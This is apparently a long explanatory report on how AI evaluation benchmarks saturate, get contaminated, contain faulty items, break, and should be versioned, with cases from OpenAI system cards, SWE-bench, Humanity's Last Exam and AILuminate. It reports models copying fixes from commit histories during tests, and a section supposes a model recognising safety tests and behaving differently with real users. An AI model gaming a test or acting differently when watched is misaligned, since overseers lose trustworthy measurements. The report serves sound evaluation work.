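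The new set immediately separated models that the old one could not. ChatGPT agent and the earlier model o3 were level on the standard test, but ChatGPT agent did better in all 11 categories of the Production Benchmarks. For threatening harassment, it scored 0.803 and o3 scored 0.672. In August 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still included both sets, but attributed some small differences on the older one to noise. OpenAI planned to stop publishing the older set. The Production Benchmarks were still in use in September 2026.

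Other tests followed:

| System card | Test | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Known jailbreaks, meaning prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules | Replaced them with an attacker that adapts over several turns |
| March 2026 | Fixed conversations about mental health and self-harm | Added simulated users who respond to the model |
| March 2026 | School-level and college-level hacking puzzles | Reported only the professional level |
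| September 2026 | Two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads | Withdrew them as saturated |
| September 2026 | Internal hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications | Withdrew them as saturated and adopted newer cyber tests |
| September 2026 | Two biology tests | Considered withdrawing them |

Replacement tests can saturate quickly. In March 2026, CVE-Bench still separated GPT-5.4 from two of OpenAI's other recent models, but by September OpenAI had retired it. ExploitBench, one of the newer cyber tests, measures whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra scored 100% even at its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some old flaws during training, so it built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed between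 June and August 2026. On that version, Astra still scored far higher than GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two prompt injection tests were probably bound to saturate. OpenAI had acknowledged in March that its prompt injection tests came from the same data it used for training, so they couldn't measure resistance to new attacks. On the replacement test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks hidden in outside material, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Failure rates show progress more clearly when scores are this high, and the share of successful attacks fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Astra scored 99.99% on a related test, where users try to override a developer's instructions, and OpenAI already considers that test saturated.

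A test built from the failures of existing models is also biased against those models. OpenAI designed the Production Benchmarks around cases that its models were handling badly. Suppose two models each fail on 2% of requests, but never on the same ones. A test made up entirely of the first model's failures would give it 0% and the second model 100%, although they are equally safe. Real tests are less extreme, but a new model will tend to look better than the one whose failures were used to build the test. OpenAI acknowledges that it expected its earlier models to do worse on a set of jailbreaks designed to defeat them. Some of ChatGPT agent's lead over o3 may come from this bias.

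Replacing a test also makes new results hard to compare with past ones. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change. It reruns a few older models on the current tests, which makes the comparisons within one card fairer. Outsiders can't extend those comparisons to other models, because they don't have the test conversations or the graders. The cards from July and August 2025 are more useful for comparison than the later ones, because they reported the old and new tests side by side and readers could see how much lower a model with a near-perfect score on the old test scored on the new one.

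## Contamination, faulty items and broken test code

A benchmark can give models clearly different scores and still mislead people about which is better. One model may have been trained on the questions, the answer key may contain mistakes, or the test code may behave differently on different computers.

### How test items reach training data

Developers train language models on text and code from the web, where most benchmark makers publish their questions. Deleting a benchmark's own files from the training data removes only some of the copies. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark from 2023, takes its tasks from bug reports in public software projects. Those projects also contain the corrected code, and their release notes describe many of the fixes, so a developer could remove every copy of SWE-bench and still train a model on the answers.

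Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen them, but its training data contained a tenth of the questions with their answers. If it gets all of those right, its score rises to 64% (0.9 × 60% + 10%). The scores of two equally capable models can differ by that much because their developers collected training data on different dates.

### What each detection method misses

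The most direct check is to search the training data for long runs of words that also appear in the test. Outsiders can rarely do this because developers seldom release the data, and the search misses translations and paraphrases. Where the data is available, the search can be revealing. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan on two older coding benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models' performance differed by 32% to 62.5% between the problems most similar to the training data and those least similar. Contamination may not explain the whole gap, because problems with many near copies online are often standard exercises and may be easier anyway.

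Benchmark makers can also put a canary string in each file, which is a sequence of characters that would not occur by chance. Developers can then filter out any file that contains it, and testers can check whether a model can complete it. This fails if someone copies the questions without the string or if a developer doesn't filter for it. A canary string could not have protected SWE-bench's answers, because they are fixes that programmers had published before the benchmark existed.

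Another method is to ask a model to recite test material. A correct recitation of something long and arbitrary is strong evidence of exposure, but a model that can't recite an item may still have learned from it.

Testers who use new questions don't need to inspect the training data or the model's memory. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench records the date of each problem, so testers can pick those published after a model's training ended. OpenAI did much the same when it rebuilt ExploitBench from recent software flaws. However, if a model does worse on the new questions, they may be harder. Rewriting old questions keeps the difficulty closer to the original, but a model that has memorised the solution method may still have an advantage.

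Fresh sets are often too small to reveal moderate contamination. If the model above scores 64% on the 500 old questions and 60% on 200 new ones, the standard error of the difference is about four points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Each set would need about 1,100 questions for a four-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

Some benchmark makers hold back questions from the start to measure whether models do suspiciously well on the public ones. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* describes a private set for this purpose, but Scale Labs doesn't report any model's score on it, so outsiders can't use it to judge a particular model.

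### Thin evidence for safety benchmarks

There is little direct evidence that safety benchmarks are contaminated. The 2026 audits that found models reciting test material looked at coding tests. The clearest safety example is OpenAI's prompt injection tests, which came from the same data it used for training. The company only suspected that Astra had memorised flaws in ExploitBench, which tests a dangerous capability.

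Safety benchmarks are exposed to contamination. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 of them and found that 27 had public repositories (online folders for code and data). One widely cited project, JailbreakBench, had published 1,803 responses from models that had been tricked into breaking their rules. The study didn't check whether any developer had trained a model on this material.

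Even if a developer had trained on the benchmark, the effect on a refusal score could go either way. A model trained on the benchmark's requests paired with refusals might refuse those requests without being more cautious in general. Training on the successful jailbreaks could instead make it more likely to comply. A coding benchmark is simpler, since exposure to the correct answers should only raise the score.

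### SWE-bench Verified

In SWE-bench, a model gets a bug report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests check whether its change solves the problem without breaking anything else. In the original version, some bug reports were too vague and some tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

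Developers soon adopted it as a standard measure for new models. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, so a misleading score could affect safeguard decisions as well as advertising.

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. It selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

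- In 49 tasks, the tests were too narrow and enforced details that the description never mentioned. One imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed.
- In 26 tasks, the tests were too wide and checked for extra work. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also covered two others that the original programmer had fixed at the same time.
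- Seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and this is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research group Epoch AI, had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. A model that failed all 82 faulty tasks and solved everything else would score 83.6%, so the best models were already close to the highest score they could fairly get.

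OpenAI also tested three models for contamination. It gave GPT-5 each task's description and correct fix, then had GPT-5 question the models over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced the bug report and the fix, including line numbers.

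The published GPT-5.2 example is less convincing because the prompt included the bug report's title, which hinted at the short fix. GPT-5 could also have leaked answers to the models it was questioning, although OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. The recitations by Claude and Gemini are hard to explain without exposure in training. But OpenAI didn't report how many tasks each model could recite, so the recitations don't show how much the exposure raised either model's score.

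Narrow tests make contamination worse, since a model can pass them by using a memorized detail that it could not have worked out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

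Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had gained in six months, so by then the benchmark's errors were as large as the progress people were using it to measure. The gain didn't necessarily come from memorization, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks, and a good programmer can sometimes guess a conventional name.

### The replacement had faults too

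OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. OpenAI's contamination check had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. By then, the best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit behind that decision. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running its tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken. A separate review of each flagged task by five engineers identified 249 as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of all the tasks were broken. The engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so they could not have caught faults it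 missed.

If models could not pass any of the broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of them. Some of the broken tasks had tests too weak to detect an incomplete fix, and this was the fault the engineers identified most often in 9.4% of the benchmark. In other cases, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. Some faults lowered the score and others raised it, so adding a fixed number of points would not correct it.

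Models could also find answers during the test itself, which a search of the training data would not catch. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. These histories record every past change to the code, including the fixes. When Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified, it deletes commits made after the date of the bug report and blocks internet access.

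Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published its overall findings but not its verdict on each task. Other testers therefore couldn't recalculate old scores using only the sound tasks. Developers also kept quoting the benchmarks after they had seen signs of memorisation. When OpenAI announced the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it mentioned such evidence in a note to the SWE-bench Pro score, and Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7.

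No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Pro. The index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in October measures coding partly with FrontierCode 2.0, a set of 132 private tasks from the coding company Cognition. FrontierCode grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest in that comparison, at 46%. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the whole index.

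Keeping tasks private reduces contamination but makes faults harder for outsiders to find. Many developers also report results on their own internal tests. Ganhotra criticises OpenAI for reporting that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on one such test, Expert-SWE, without disclosing its contents or how they had been checked. When an independent company runs a private test on many developers' models, as Artificial Analysis does with FrontierCode, the scores are at least comparable, but the benchmark's owner is still responsible for the quality of the tasks.

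### Wrong questions and wrong answers

Faulty items are also common in knowledge tests. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the virology questions they analysed from MMLU. The error rate across the whole of MMLU was 6.49%. A low overall error rate can therefore hide a subject in which most questions are faulty. This is a particular risk in virology, where a developer might use the scores as a rough check on dangerous biological knowledge.

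Humanity's Last Exam was vulnerable to errors because of how its makers selected questions. Experts submitted more than 70,000 questions, and human reviewers considered only the about 13,000 that several leading models had failed. A question with a wrong official answer passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

A low error rate among submissions could become a high one among the questions selected. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of the 70,000 questions were submitted with a wrong answer and that the models never gave that answer. All 3,500 would pass the filter, along with 9,500 sound questions, so 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers would have wrong answers.

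The later reviews did not remove all the errors. The research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

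In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain because they could not tell whether the question and answer were valid. A revised or uncertain question does not necessarily mean that the benchmark had been marking correct answers wrong.

The change in scores gives a better estimate of how many items were wrong. Eight models scored on average 7 to 10 points higher on the repaired version, and 30 to 40 points higher on items where the original question or answer was wrong. If those items produced the whole gain, they made up roughly a quarter of the test. The reviewers used models' answers to help find suspicious items, which could have favoured repairs that agreed with the models. However, human experts made the final decisions, and the estimate is close to FutureHouse's figure for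 two subjects.

The benchmark's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have also been repairing it. They paid people to report errors until March 2025 and removed questions that a web search could easily answer. They have since maintained an updated version, HLE-Rolling, and replaced some of its easy questions with harder ones from their held-out set. This keeps the test difficult, but once a held-out question is public, nobody can use it to check for contamination.

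The two organisations also produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis switched from the original to HLE-Diamond in October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6 Astra 64%. Both got 78% on reasoning, so the four-point difference came entirely from knowledge, where they scored 58% and 50%. If three-quarters of the questions had tested reasoning, the difference would have been two points.

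A shorter test also has a larger margin of error. For a score of 68%, the margin is about 2.9 points either way with 1,000 questions and 1.8 points with 2,500. The larger margin is worth accepting if the shorter test has far fewer wrong answers in its answer key, because adding faulty questions would narrow the margin without making the score more accurate.

### Test code that no longer runs

A benchmark with sound questions is still useful only if other people can run it. Chu and colleagues tested whether this was possible for the 31 safety benchmarks in their study, which covered jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (a model's false statements). These were all the benchmarks that met their criteria between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 1 November 2024. For comparison, they collected 382 other papers on the same subjects, 168 of which had public repositories.

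Two doctoral researchers, one senior and one junior, separately followed each repository's instructions on a server with four powerful graphics processors. They allowed up to four hours for setup and repairs before declaring the code unusable, and recorded every change not in the instructions. If their results differed, the study used the more favourable result. The work took more than 220 hours.

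Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification, and only 16% had flawless installation guides. These percentages include benchmarks that had published no code. The counts behind them, worked out from the paper's percentages, are:

| Result | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ran without modification | 12 |
| Ran after modification | 9 |
| Did not run | 3 |
| No public repository, or no code in it | 7 |
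| Total | 31 |

Half of the 24 benchmarks with code therefore ran as published. The paper's later figure of 61% of repositories needing modification is too high because it includes the seven with nothing to run. Getting the usable benchmarks to work and running them still took about two hours on average, even for people who knew the field.

The most common problems were mismatched versions of software libraries (packages of code that other programs use) and file paths that existed only on the original author's computer. If a benchmark's installation file names a library without a version number, the installer normally fetches the newest version, which several years later may no longer work with the benchmark's code.

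Version 1.0 of OpenAI's Python library caused this problem by changing how programs send requests to a model. Old benchmark scripts that didn't specify a library version then stopped working. One researcher might repair a script by installing the old library, while another might rewrite the requests for the new one and could easily change a setting in the process, such as the maximum length of a reply.

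In an invented example, both researchers send the same 400 harmful requests to the same model. It gives 60 unsafe replies, but half begin with a warning and become harmful only near the end. The researcher who keeps the full replies reports an unsafe rate of 15%. The other researcher's repair cuts replies short, so the grader marks only 30 as unsafe and the reported rate is 7.5%. Both publish their results under the benchmark's name, and a reader would probably conclude that the second researcher's model was safer.

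Chu and colleagues inferred this risk from the number of repairs and did not measure how far published scores had diverged. SWE-bench Verified has some real examples of the underlying problem. Epoch AI excludes 16 of its 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on Epoch's computers, for instance because they need internet access or incompatible library versions. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

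Leaving out 16 tasks could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and Epoch AI expects the real effect to be far smaller. The software around a model can affect scores more. When Epoch AI upgraded the tools, the test environment and the limits on text length in February 2026, models' scores improved significantly. Epoch AI gave the new setup its own version number, retested key models and removed the older results from its main graph.

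The benchmarks' authors made more changes to their repositories than the comparison papers' authors did, and made them more often. They also seemed to reply faster to reported problems, though this finding was less reliable and often disappeared when Chu and colleagues left out a single benchmark. The extra upkeep wasn't enough to keep the code usable, so neglect doesn't fully explain the poor results.

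Researchers also have little incentive to do more. Benchmarks whose code ran unmodified had more citations than those with no accessible code, but neither code quality nor maintenance frequency was clearly related to citations. Having a famous co-author predicted citations much better. These are correlations, and citations are only a rough measure of use. The study also found no significant improvement over time in code quality or in whether the code ran, although installation guides became more common.

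### Graders that fall behind the models

An automatic grader can become less reliable even if the questions and code stay the same. Developers often adjust a grader until it agrees with people about current models' answers, but a later model may give a correct answer in a form the grader doesn't recognise, or a wrong one that is persuasive enough to pass.

SWE-bench Verified has a related problem. Its tests reflect one programmer's solution instead of older models' answers, but they too became less informative as models improved. A model that solves half of the 500 tasks fails 250, and the 82 known faulty tasks can account for at most a third of those failures. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95, and the same faulty tasks could account for up to 86% of them.

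Directly measuring how a tuned grader decays would require people to check its verdicts on several generations of models. The grader for Humanity's Last Exam would be a good candidate. Scale Labs uses a January 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-mini to compare each reply with the official answer, even when the reply comes from a much newer model. Scale Labs acknowledges that another judge might decide some borderline cases differently, such as whether a number is precise enough.

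The decay there is probably small, because most of the answers are short and the judge is given the correct one. Deciding whether a long reply is harmful is harder, and an old grader may miss harm that a newer model expresses in an unfamiliar way. Replacing the grader makes old and new scores hard to compare, as retraining Perspective did, unless someone regrades the old answers.

### Models that recognise a test

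A model may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2, while working on the Django task, wrote in its reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior". This may not matter much in a coding test, because the model still has to produce working code.

A model's ability to recognise tests is a more serious problem for safety tests, which are supposed to predict how the model will behave in ordinary use. A model that recognises a refusal test could refuse a harmful request there and comply when a real user makes the same request. The test score can't show whether it does this. Well-known questions and artificial wording make a test easier to recognise, so old public benchmarks are likely to be the worst affected. Tests built from real conversations, like the one OpenAI used for GPT-5.4, should give a model fewer clues.

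## Version records, owners and review dates

When Epoch AI upgraded its coding tests in February 2026, it gave the new setup a version number so that readers could tell old scores from new ones. Jigsaw retrained Perspective for years without giving users a version number to cite. The EvalEval project collects evaluation results from many sources, but it has complete documentation of the setup for only about 3% of its scores. It warns that claims of one model beating another are often invalid because the testers used different setups.

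### What a version record should hold

A version record needs an identifier that nobody reuses, the date of the change, a description of it, the reason for it, and a note of which older results are still comparable. The details depend on the artifact:

| Artifact | What the identifier covers | What to record about a change | What stays comparable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | The list for one language or region, and each entry in it | The evidence for the word's meaning, and when the sample posts were written | Removal counts for entries that did not change |
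| Written policy | The document and each clause | The old and new wording, and the cases that prompted the edit | Labels made under clauses that the edit did not affect |
| Classifier | The model, its threshold and, for a guard model, the policy prompt | The dates of the training data and the reason for retraining | Nothing, until somebody rescores stored text with the new version |
| Evaluation suite | The questions, grader, prompts, time limits and software versions | Questions added or removed, and any correction to the scoring | Results on questions whose wording, grading and settings are the same |

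To judge whether an entry is still necessary, a later reviewer needs to know why it was added, but the reason is easy to leave out. If OpenAI's filter on the name Brian Hood had included the note "added because the current model makes a false claim about him", a reviewer would have known to ask a newer model about Hood.

San Joaquin and colleagues recommend giving benchmarks digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that journals give to articles. A DOI still leads to a dataset after its web address changes, and if each version has its own DOI, a citation can specify which one a tester used. They also want the version number to appear beside the benchmark's name wherever anyone mentions it.

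One suggestion is to assume that any model tested before a test's version changed was tested on the earlier version. That is reasonable for old results, but the date is less helpful for results produced after the change, because a tester may still be using a copy downloaded before it. Testers therefore have to state which version they used.

### How test maintainers number their changes

The lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI, is a widely used open-source program for testing language models. Each test, or "task", has a short file that specifies its dataset, prompt and scoring method. The program's *Your First Task* tells contributors to put a version number in this file, raise it whenever they make a breaking change, and add an entry to the task's changelog. According to Hartmann and colleagues, each entry has a date, a description and a link to the proposed edit.

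This takes a few minutes, but it relies on the contributor noticing that a change is breaking. For example, the guide warns that a template should not add a space between a question and its answer, because the program already adds one. Someone who later deletes a stray space may see this as tidying, although it alters every prompt in the test.

Inspect Evals is a collection of more than 200 tasks that the UK's AI Security Institute supports. According to its *Task Versioning*, each task's version has a number and a letter, such as 3-A. The number goes up when a change could give the same model a different score, for example a new prompt or a corrected grader. The letter advances when a change affects only how people run the task, such as renaming a setting from "max_toks" to "max_tokens", so results from 3-A and 3-B can be compared directly.

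Ordinary software version numbers are less suitable for this purpose. *Versioning*, from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks for AI agents, describes a conventional three-part number. By convention, a bug fix raises only the last part, which users take to mean that they can upgrade safely. But fixing a bug in a test's grader may change every score. Inspect Evals uses conventional numbers for its software releases but compares results by the separate task number.

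Its changelog for MLE-bench, which has AI agents enter past machine learning competitions, shows why the distinction is useful. On 19 February 2026 the maintainers dropped a competition about recognising whale calls because its data was no longer available. A week later they raised a time limit to six minutes, and the task went from version 3-A to 4-B. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* points out that a model with more time may submit better work, so part of any improvement between the two versions could come from the time limit. The changelog entry gives no reason for the new limit, so a reader has to look for one in the original proposal.

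### Pinned versions and "latest"

A program can request a classifier or grader by an exact version or by an alias for the current one, such as OpenAI's "omni-moderation-latest". An alias suits a website that moderates comments because the site gets improvements automatically, although it should recheck its threshold after each update. A researcher repeating a measurement needs an exact version.

Pinning a model version creates its own upkeep, because the version becomes outdated and its provider may withdraw it. Both problems came up in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of language models that grade essays. Upgrading to a newer version in the same model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Another version became unavailable during the study when its provider restricted access to older models.

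The study also regraded the same 20 essays on a schedule and compared the scores, a low-effort check that detected four of the five shifts. Averaging several runs made a grader's scores steadier but no more accurate, because every run had the same bias. Comparing the grader's scores with human scores on 30 to 100 essays removed most of the removable error.

A grader that agrees with people as well as a withdrawn one did isn't necessarily an adequate replacement. Two models in the study correlated equally well with human scores but differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. These figures come from essay grading and may not apply to graders that look for harmful content, but a safety team could run the same check on a few dozen stored replies.

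A tester has to record more than a model's name. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, note that identical models can give different outputs when run on different software, even with nominally matching settings. A hosting service may also block a request before the model receives it. If a tester counts that blocked request as a safe reply in a refusal test, the model gets credit for the host's filter. The record should therefore include the host and list blocked requests separately.

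### AILuminate's versions

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit industry consortium. It covers 12 hazard categories and has more than 24,000 prompts per language. Half of these are for practice, and MLCommons keeps the other half private for the official test.

MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons only between official results from the same benchmark, version and language. A developer that quotes its grade must state all three and the date it retrieved the result. Developers may not publish practice scores. MLCommons can legally enforce these rules because they are conditions for using the AILuminate trademark, whereas lm-evaluation-harness depends on testers' good habits.

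The version is especially important because most of AILuminate's grades are relative to a reference system. MLCommons grades a model "Good" if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many violating replies as the reference, and "Fair" if it gives more than 1.5 times as many. Suppose 2% of replies from both a model and the reference are violating, so the model is "Good". If MLCommons adopts a safer reference with a rate of 1%, the unchanged model becomes "Fair".

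Version information needs upkeep too. The same overview page lists Chinese as supported in one place and as still in development in another. A third passage says version 1.0 supports English, with other languages to follow.

In April 2026 MLCommons (2026) published a plan for keeping the prompts up to date. MLCommons will replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish between models or have become too easy, rather than on a fixed date. Each prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when and how they wrote it, and why MLCommons included it. After each replacement, MLCommons will check that the set still covers every hazard and a range of difficulty. Human reviewers will judge the cases that are hard to grade automatically.

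MLCommons supports the plan with figures from BenchRisk, a framework for rating benchmarks. The median longevity score across 26 benchmarks was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75. BenchRisk rates possible failures and the precautions against them, and *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) states that the framework assumes benchmark organisations describe their own work faithfully. AILuminate's score is therefore evidence of good precautions, such as the reserve prompts it can rotate in. Only repeated testing over several years could show how long the benchmark lasts.

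Continuous replacement also makes results harder to compare. If MLCommons replaces a tenth of the prompts in a version, two models tested a month apart will have answered partly different questions. MLCommons then has to give each set of prompts its own version number or show that the new prompts are as hard as the old ones.

### Linking results across versions

Suppose a developer tests model A on version 1 of a safety test, and 6% of its answers are harmful. A year later the developer tests model B on version 2 and gets 9%. Model A appears safer until the developer reruns it on version 2:

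| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6% | 12% |
| Model B | Not tested | 9% |

On the same questions, B gives fewer harmful answers than A. Version 2 is harder, at least for A. The developer should also check the size of the test. With 400 prompts, a gap between 12% and 9% could easily be due to chance. It would take about 800 prompts for that gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

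The developer could instead run model B on version 1. Inspect Evals describes both approaches and warns that either can be expensive. Rerunning A on the new version is usually better, since that version presumably corrects faults in version 1, and B may have seen version 1's questions in training. Running B on version 1 is the fallback if A is no longer available. If the two versions share some questions and the developer kept A's answers to them, it can also compare the models on those questions without rerunning A.

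The rerun doesn't show how to convert other scores. A's rate doubled, an increase of six points. Halving B's 9% gives an estimate of 4.5% on version 1, while subtracting six points gives 3%. One model's data isn't enough to tell which method is right, and both could be wrong if version 2 added a type of attack that A handles badly and B handles well.

METR's "time horizon" is how long a person takes on tasks that a model completes half the time. Seven models have results on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's task set. Costa (2026) compared these results in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* and found that a doubling of the time horizon on version 1.0 corresponded to roughly a 2.3-fold increase on version 1.1. Joining the two sets of results without adjustment would therefore make progress look faster after the switch.

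Seven models allow only a rough estimate, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.6. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% departure from a simple shift would require testing about 31 models on both versions, if they were as varied as these seven. Few benchmark makers could test that many for every revision. It is more realistic to retest the few models being compared and not convert the other models' scores.

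AI testers have an advantage over school examiners, who can rarely ask the same pupils to sit every version of an exam. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), every model answered every question, so the models linked the different parts of the benchmark. Open models are the best choice for this because anyone can download them and run them again years later, while a closed model may become unavailable before the next version of the test comes out.

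### Debt cards

Version records describe changes already made, so work that a team has put off needs a separate record, such as the debt card that Wallich and Douglas propose. In their example, a developer turns a chatbot into an agent, a system that can act as well as talk. Safeguards that were adequate for conversation may not cover the new actions.

The card below is an invented one for a shopping assistant that has just gained the ability to place orders:

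| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Gap | The classifier and tests cover what the assistant writes, but not what it buys |
| Principal (work to close the gap) | Label records of past orders, retrain the classifier and write new tests: three people for six weeks |
| Interest (extra work while it stays open) | Staff check suspicious orders by hand, ten hours a week |
| Exposure (possible harm in the meantime) | Unwanted purchases of up to $200 each, paid for by customers |
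| Temporary measure | The customer must confirm every order |
| Owner | The head of payments safety, who can switch off ordering |
| Review date | 1 March |
| Triggers for an earlier review | A new model, a higher spending limit, or a confirmed purchase that the customer did not want |

Exposure needs its own line because a manager who looked only at labour costs would postpone the repair for more than a year, while customers carried the risk. The repair would take three people six weeks at 40 hours a week, or 720 hours in total. At ten hours of manual checking a week, it would take 72 weeks to save as much staff time as it used.

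The temporary measure could also weaken within months, because customers who confirm many correct orders may start to approve them without reading. The owner should check how often customers reject an order as well as the number of complaints.

### How a known gap leads to a decision

A card with only the first four fields describes a problem but makes nobody responsible for dealing with it. The owner should be a named person or post with the authority to pay for the repair or restrict the product. If the card names a whole team, each member can assume someone else is handling it. If it names an engineer with no budget, the engineer can only respond to the review by making another request.

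Scheduled reviews catch slow drift, such as customers' growing carelessness, which may never produce a single alarming event. Triggers are for sudden changes that can't wait until the next review date. They have to be specific enough for two people to agree on whether one has occurred, such as "a higher spending limit" rather than "a significant increase in risk."

At the review, the owner decides whether to close the gap, restrict the feature, withdraw it, or accept the exposure until another date. Accepting the exposure may be sensible, but the owner should write down the reason and what would change the decision. Otherwise a team can renew the same card every quarter without reconsidering it.

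The card should also specify what happens if nobody does the review. For the shopping assistant, the safest default is to switch off ordering. For a rule that restricts users, it can be better to let the restriction lapse. In Meta's image banks, for example, enforcement on a suspicious item stops if reviewers miss their deadline. But if an entire slur list lapsed, every attack it had been catching would get through. An organisation therefore has to choose the default for each artifact based on which error would do more harm.

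### Evidence that registers work

Wallich and Douglas's proposal is untested, so nobody knows whether teams that use debt cards close gaps sooner. There is limited but somewhat encouraging evidence for regular checking, which is only one part of a register. The essay study supports scheduled checks against a fixed sample, and the rescue drone team caught its faulty landing rule by repeating its hazard analysis.

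Yearly audits of Meta's slur lists did not promptly remove "tugeges", which suggests that scheduled reviews are not always enough. A review date may mainly reassure people if there are no staff to carry out the review.

Registers could also do harm, because managers may treat a gap as dealt with once it is on a card. A detailed list of weaknesses would also help an attacker and hurt the company in a lawsuit, which gives staff a reason to describe gaps vaguely. A company could reduce this problem by publishing only the number of open cards, their age and how many reviews are overdue, while letting auditors see the full text.

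A large developer could run a trial fairly easily by giving cards to some teams and not others, then measuring how long each team takes to update its labels and tests after a policy edit. Counting closed cards would be a poor measure, because teams could close the easy ones first or never open the hard ones.

### Who does the work and who pays

Companies have commercial reasons to leave a flawed benchmark alone. San Joaquin and colleagues point out that changing it interrupts the leaderboard, can invalidate earlier claims and complicates public messaging. A benchmark's makers may also resist changes to protect their past work and reputation. San Joaquin and colleagues recommend that every benchmark have a contact person, which takes little effort and at least gives users somewhere to report a fault.

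Academic researchers have a different problem, because universities and conferences give little credit for upkeep. Hartmann and colleagues argue that attempts to build shared moderation tools stalled because peers regarded the work as service rather than research. They want funders, conference committees and tenure committees to value this work more. That would address the weak incentives that Chu and colleagues found among people who create safety benchmarks.

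Another organisation can also take over an artifact that its maker no longer wants to run. Dynabench, a platform where people write questions that current AI models get wrong, began at Meta. Hartmann and colleagues report that it avoided a shutdown by moving to MLCommons in 2022. They contrast this with Jigsaw's Perspective, and suggest that Jigsaw could still fund a transition or hand the project to a group able to maintain it.

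The transfer is a useful precedent, but it shows only that a company can give away a benchmark platform. The new host then has to pay for computers and staff. Perspective would be harder to transfer because its owner would have to release a model and its training materials, and the new host would need to retrain the model as language changed.

Hartmann and colleagues propose a permanent working group run by three scholarly associations, for computational linguistics, computing and communication research. The group could take over tools that companies retire. It would have its own funding, which would fit the funding requirement on their list for a successor to Perspective. The group is still only a proposal.

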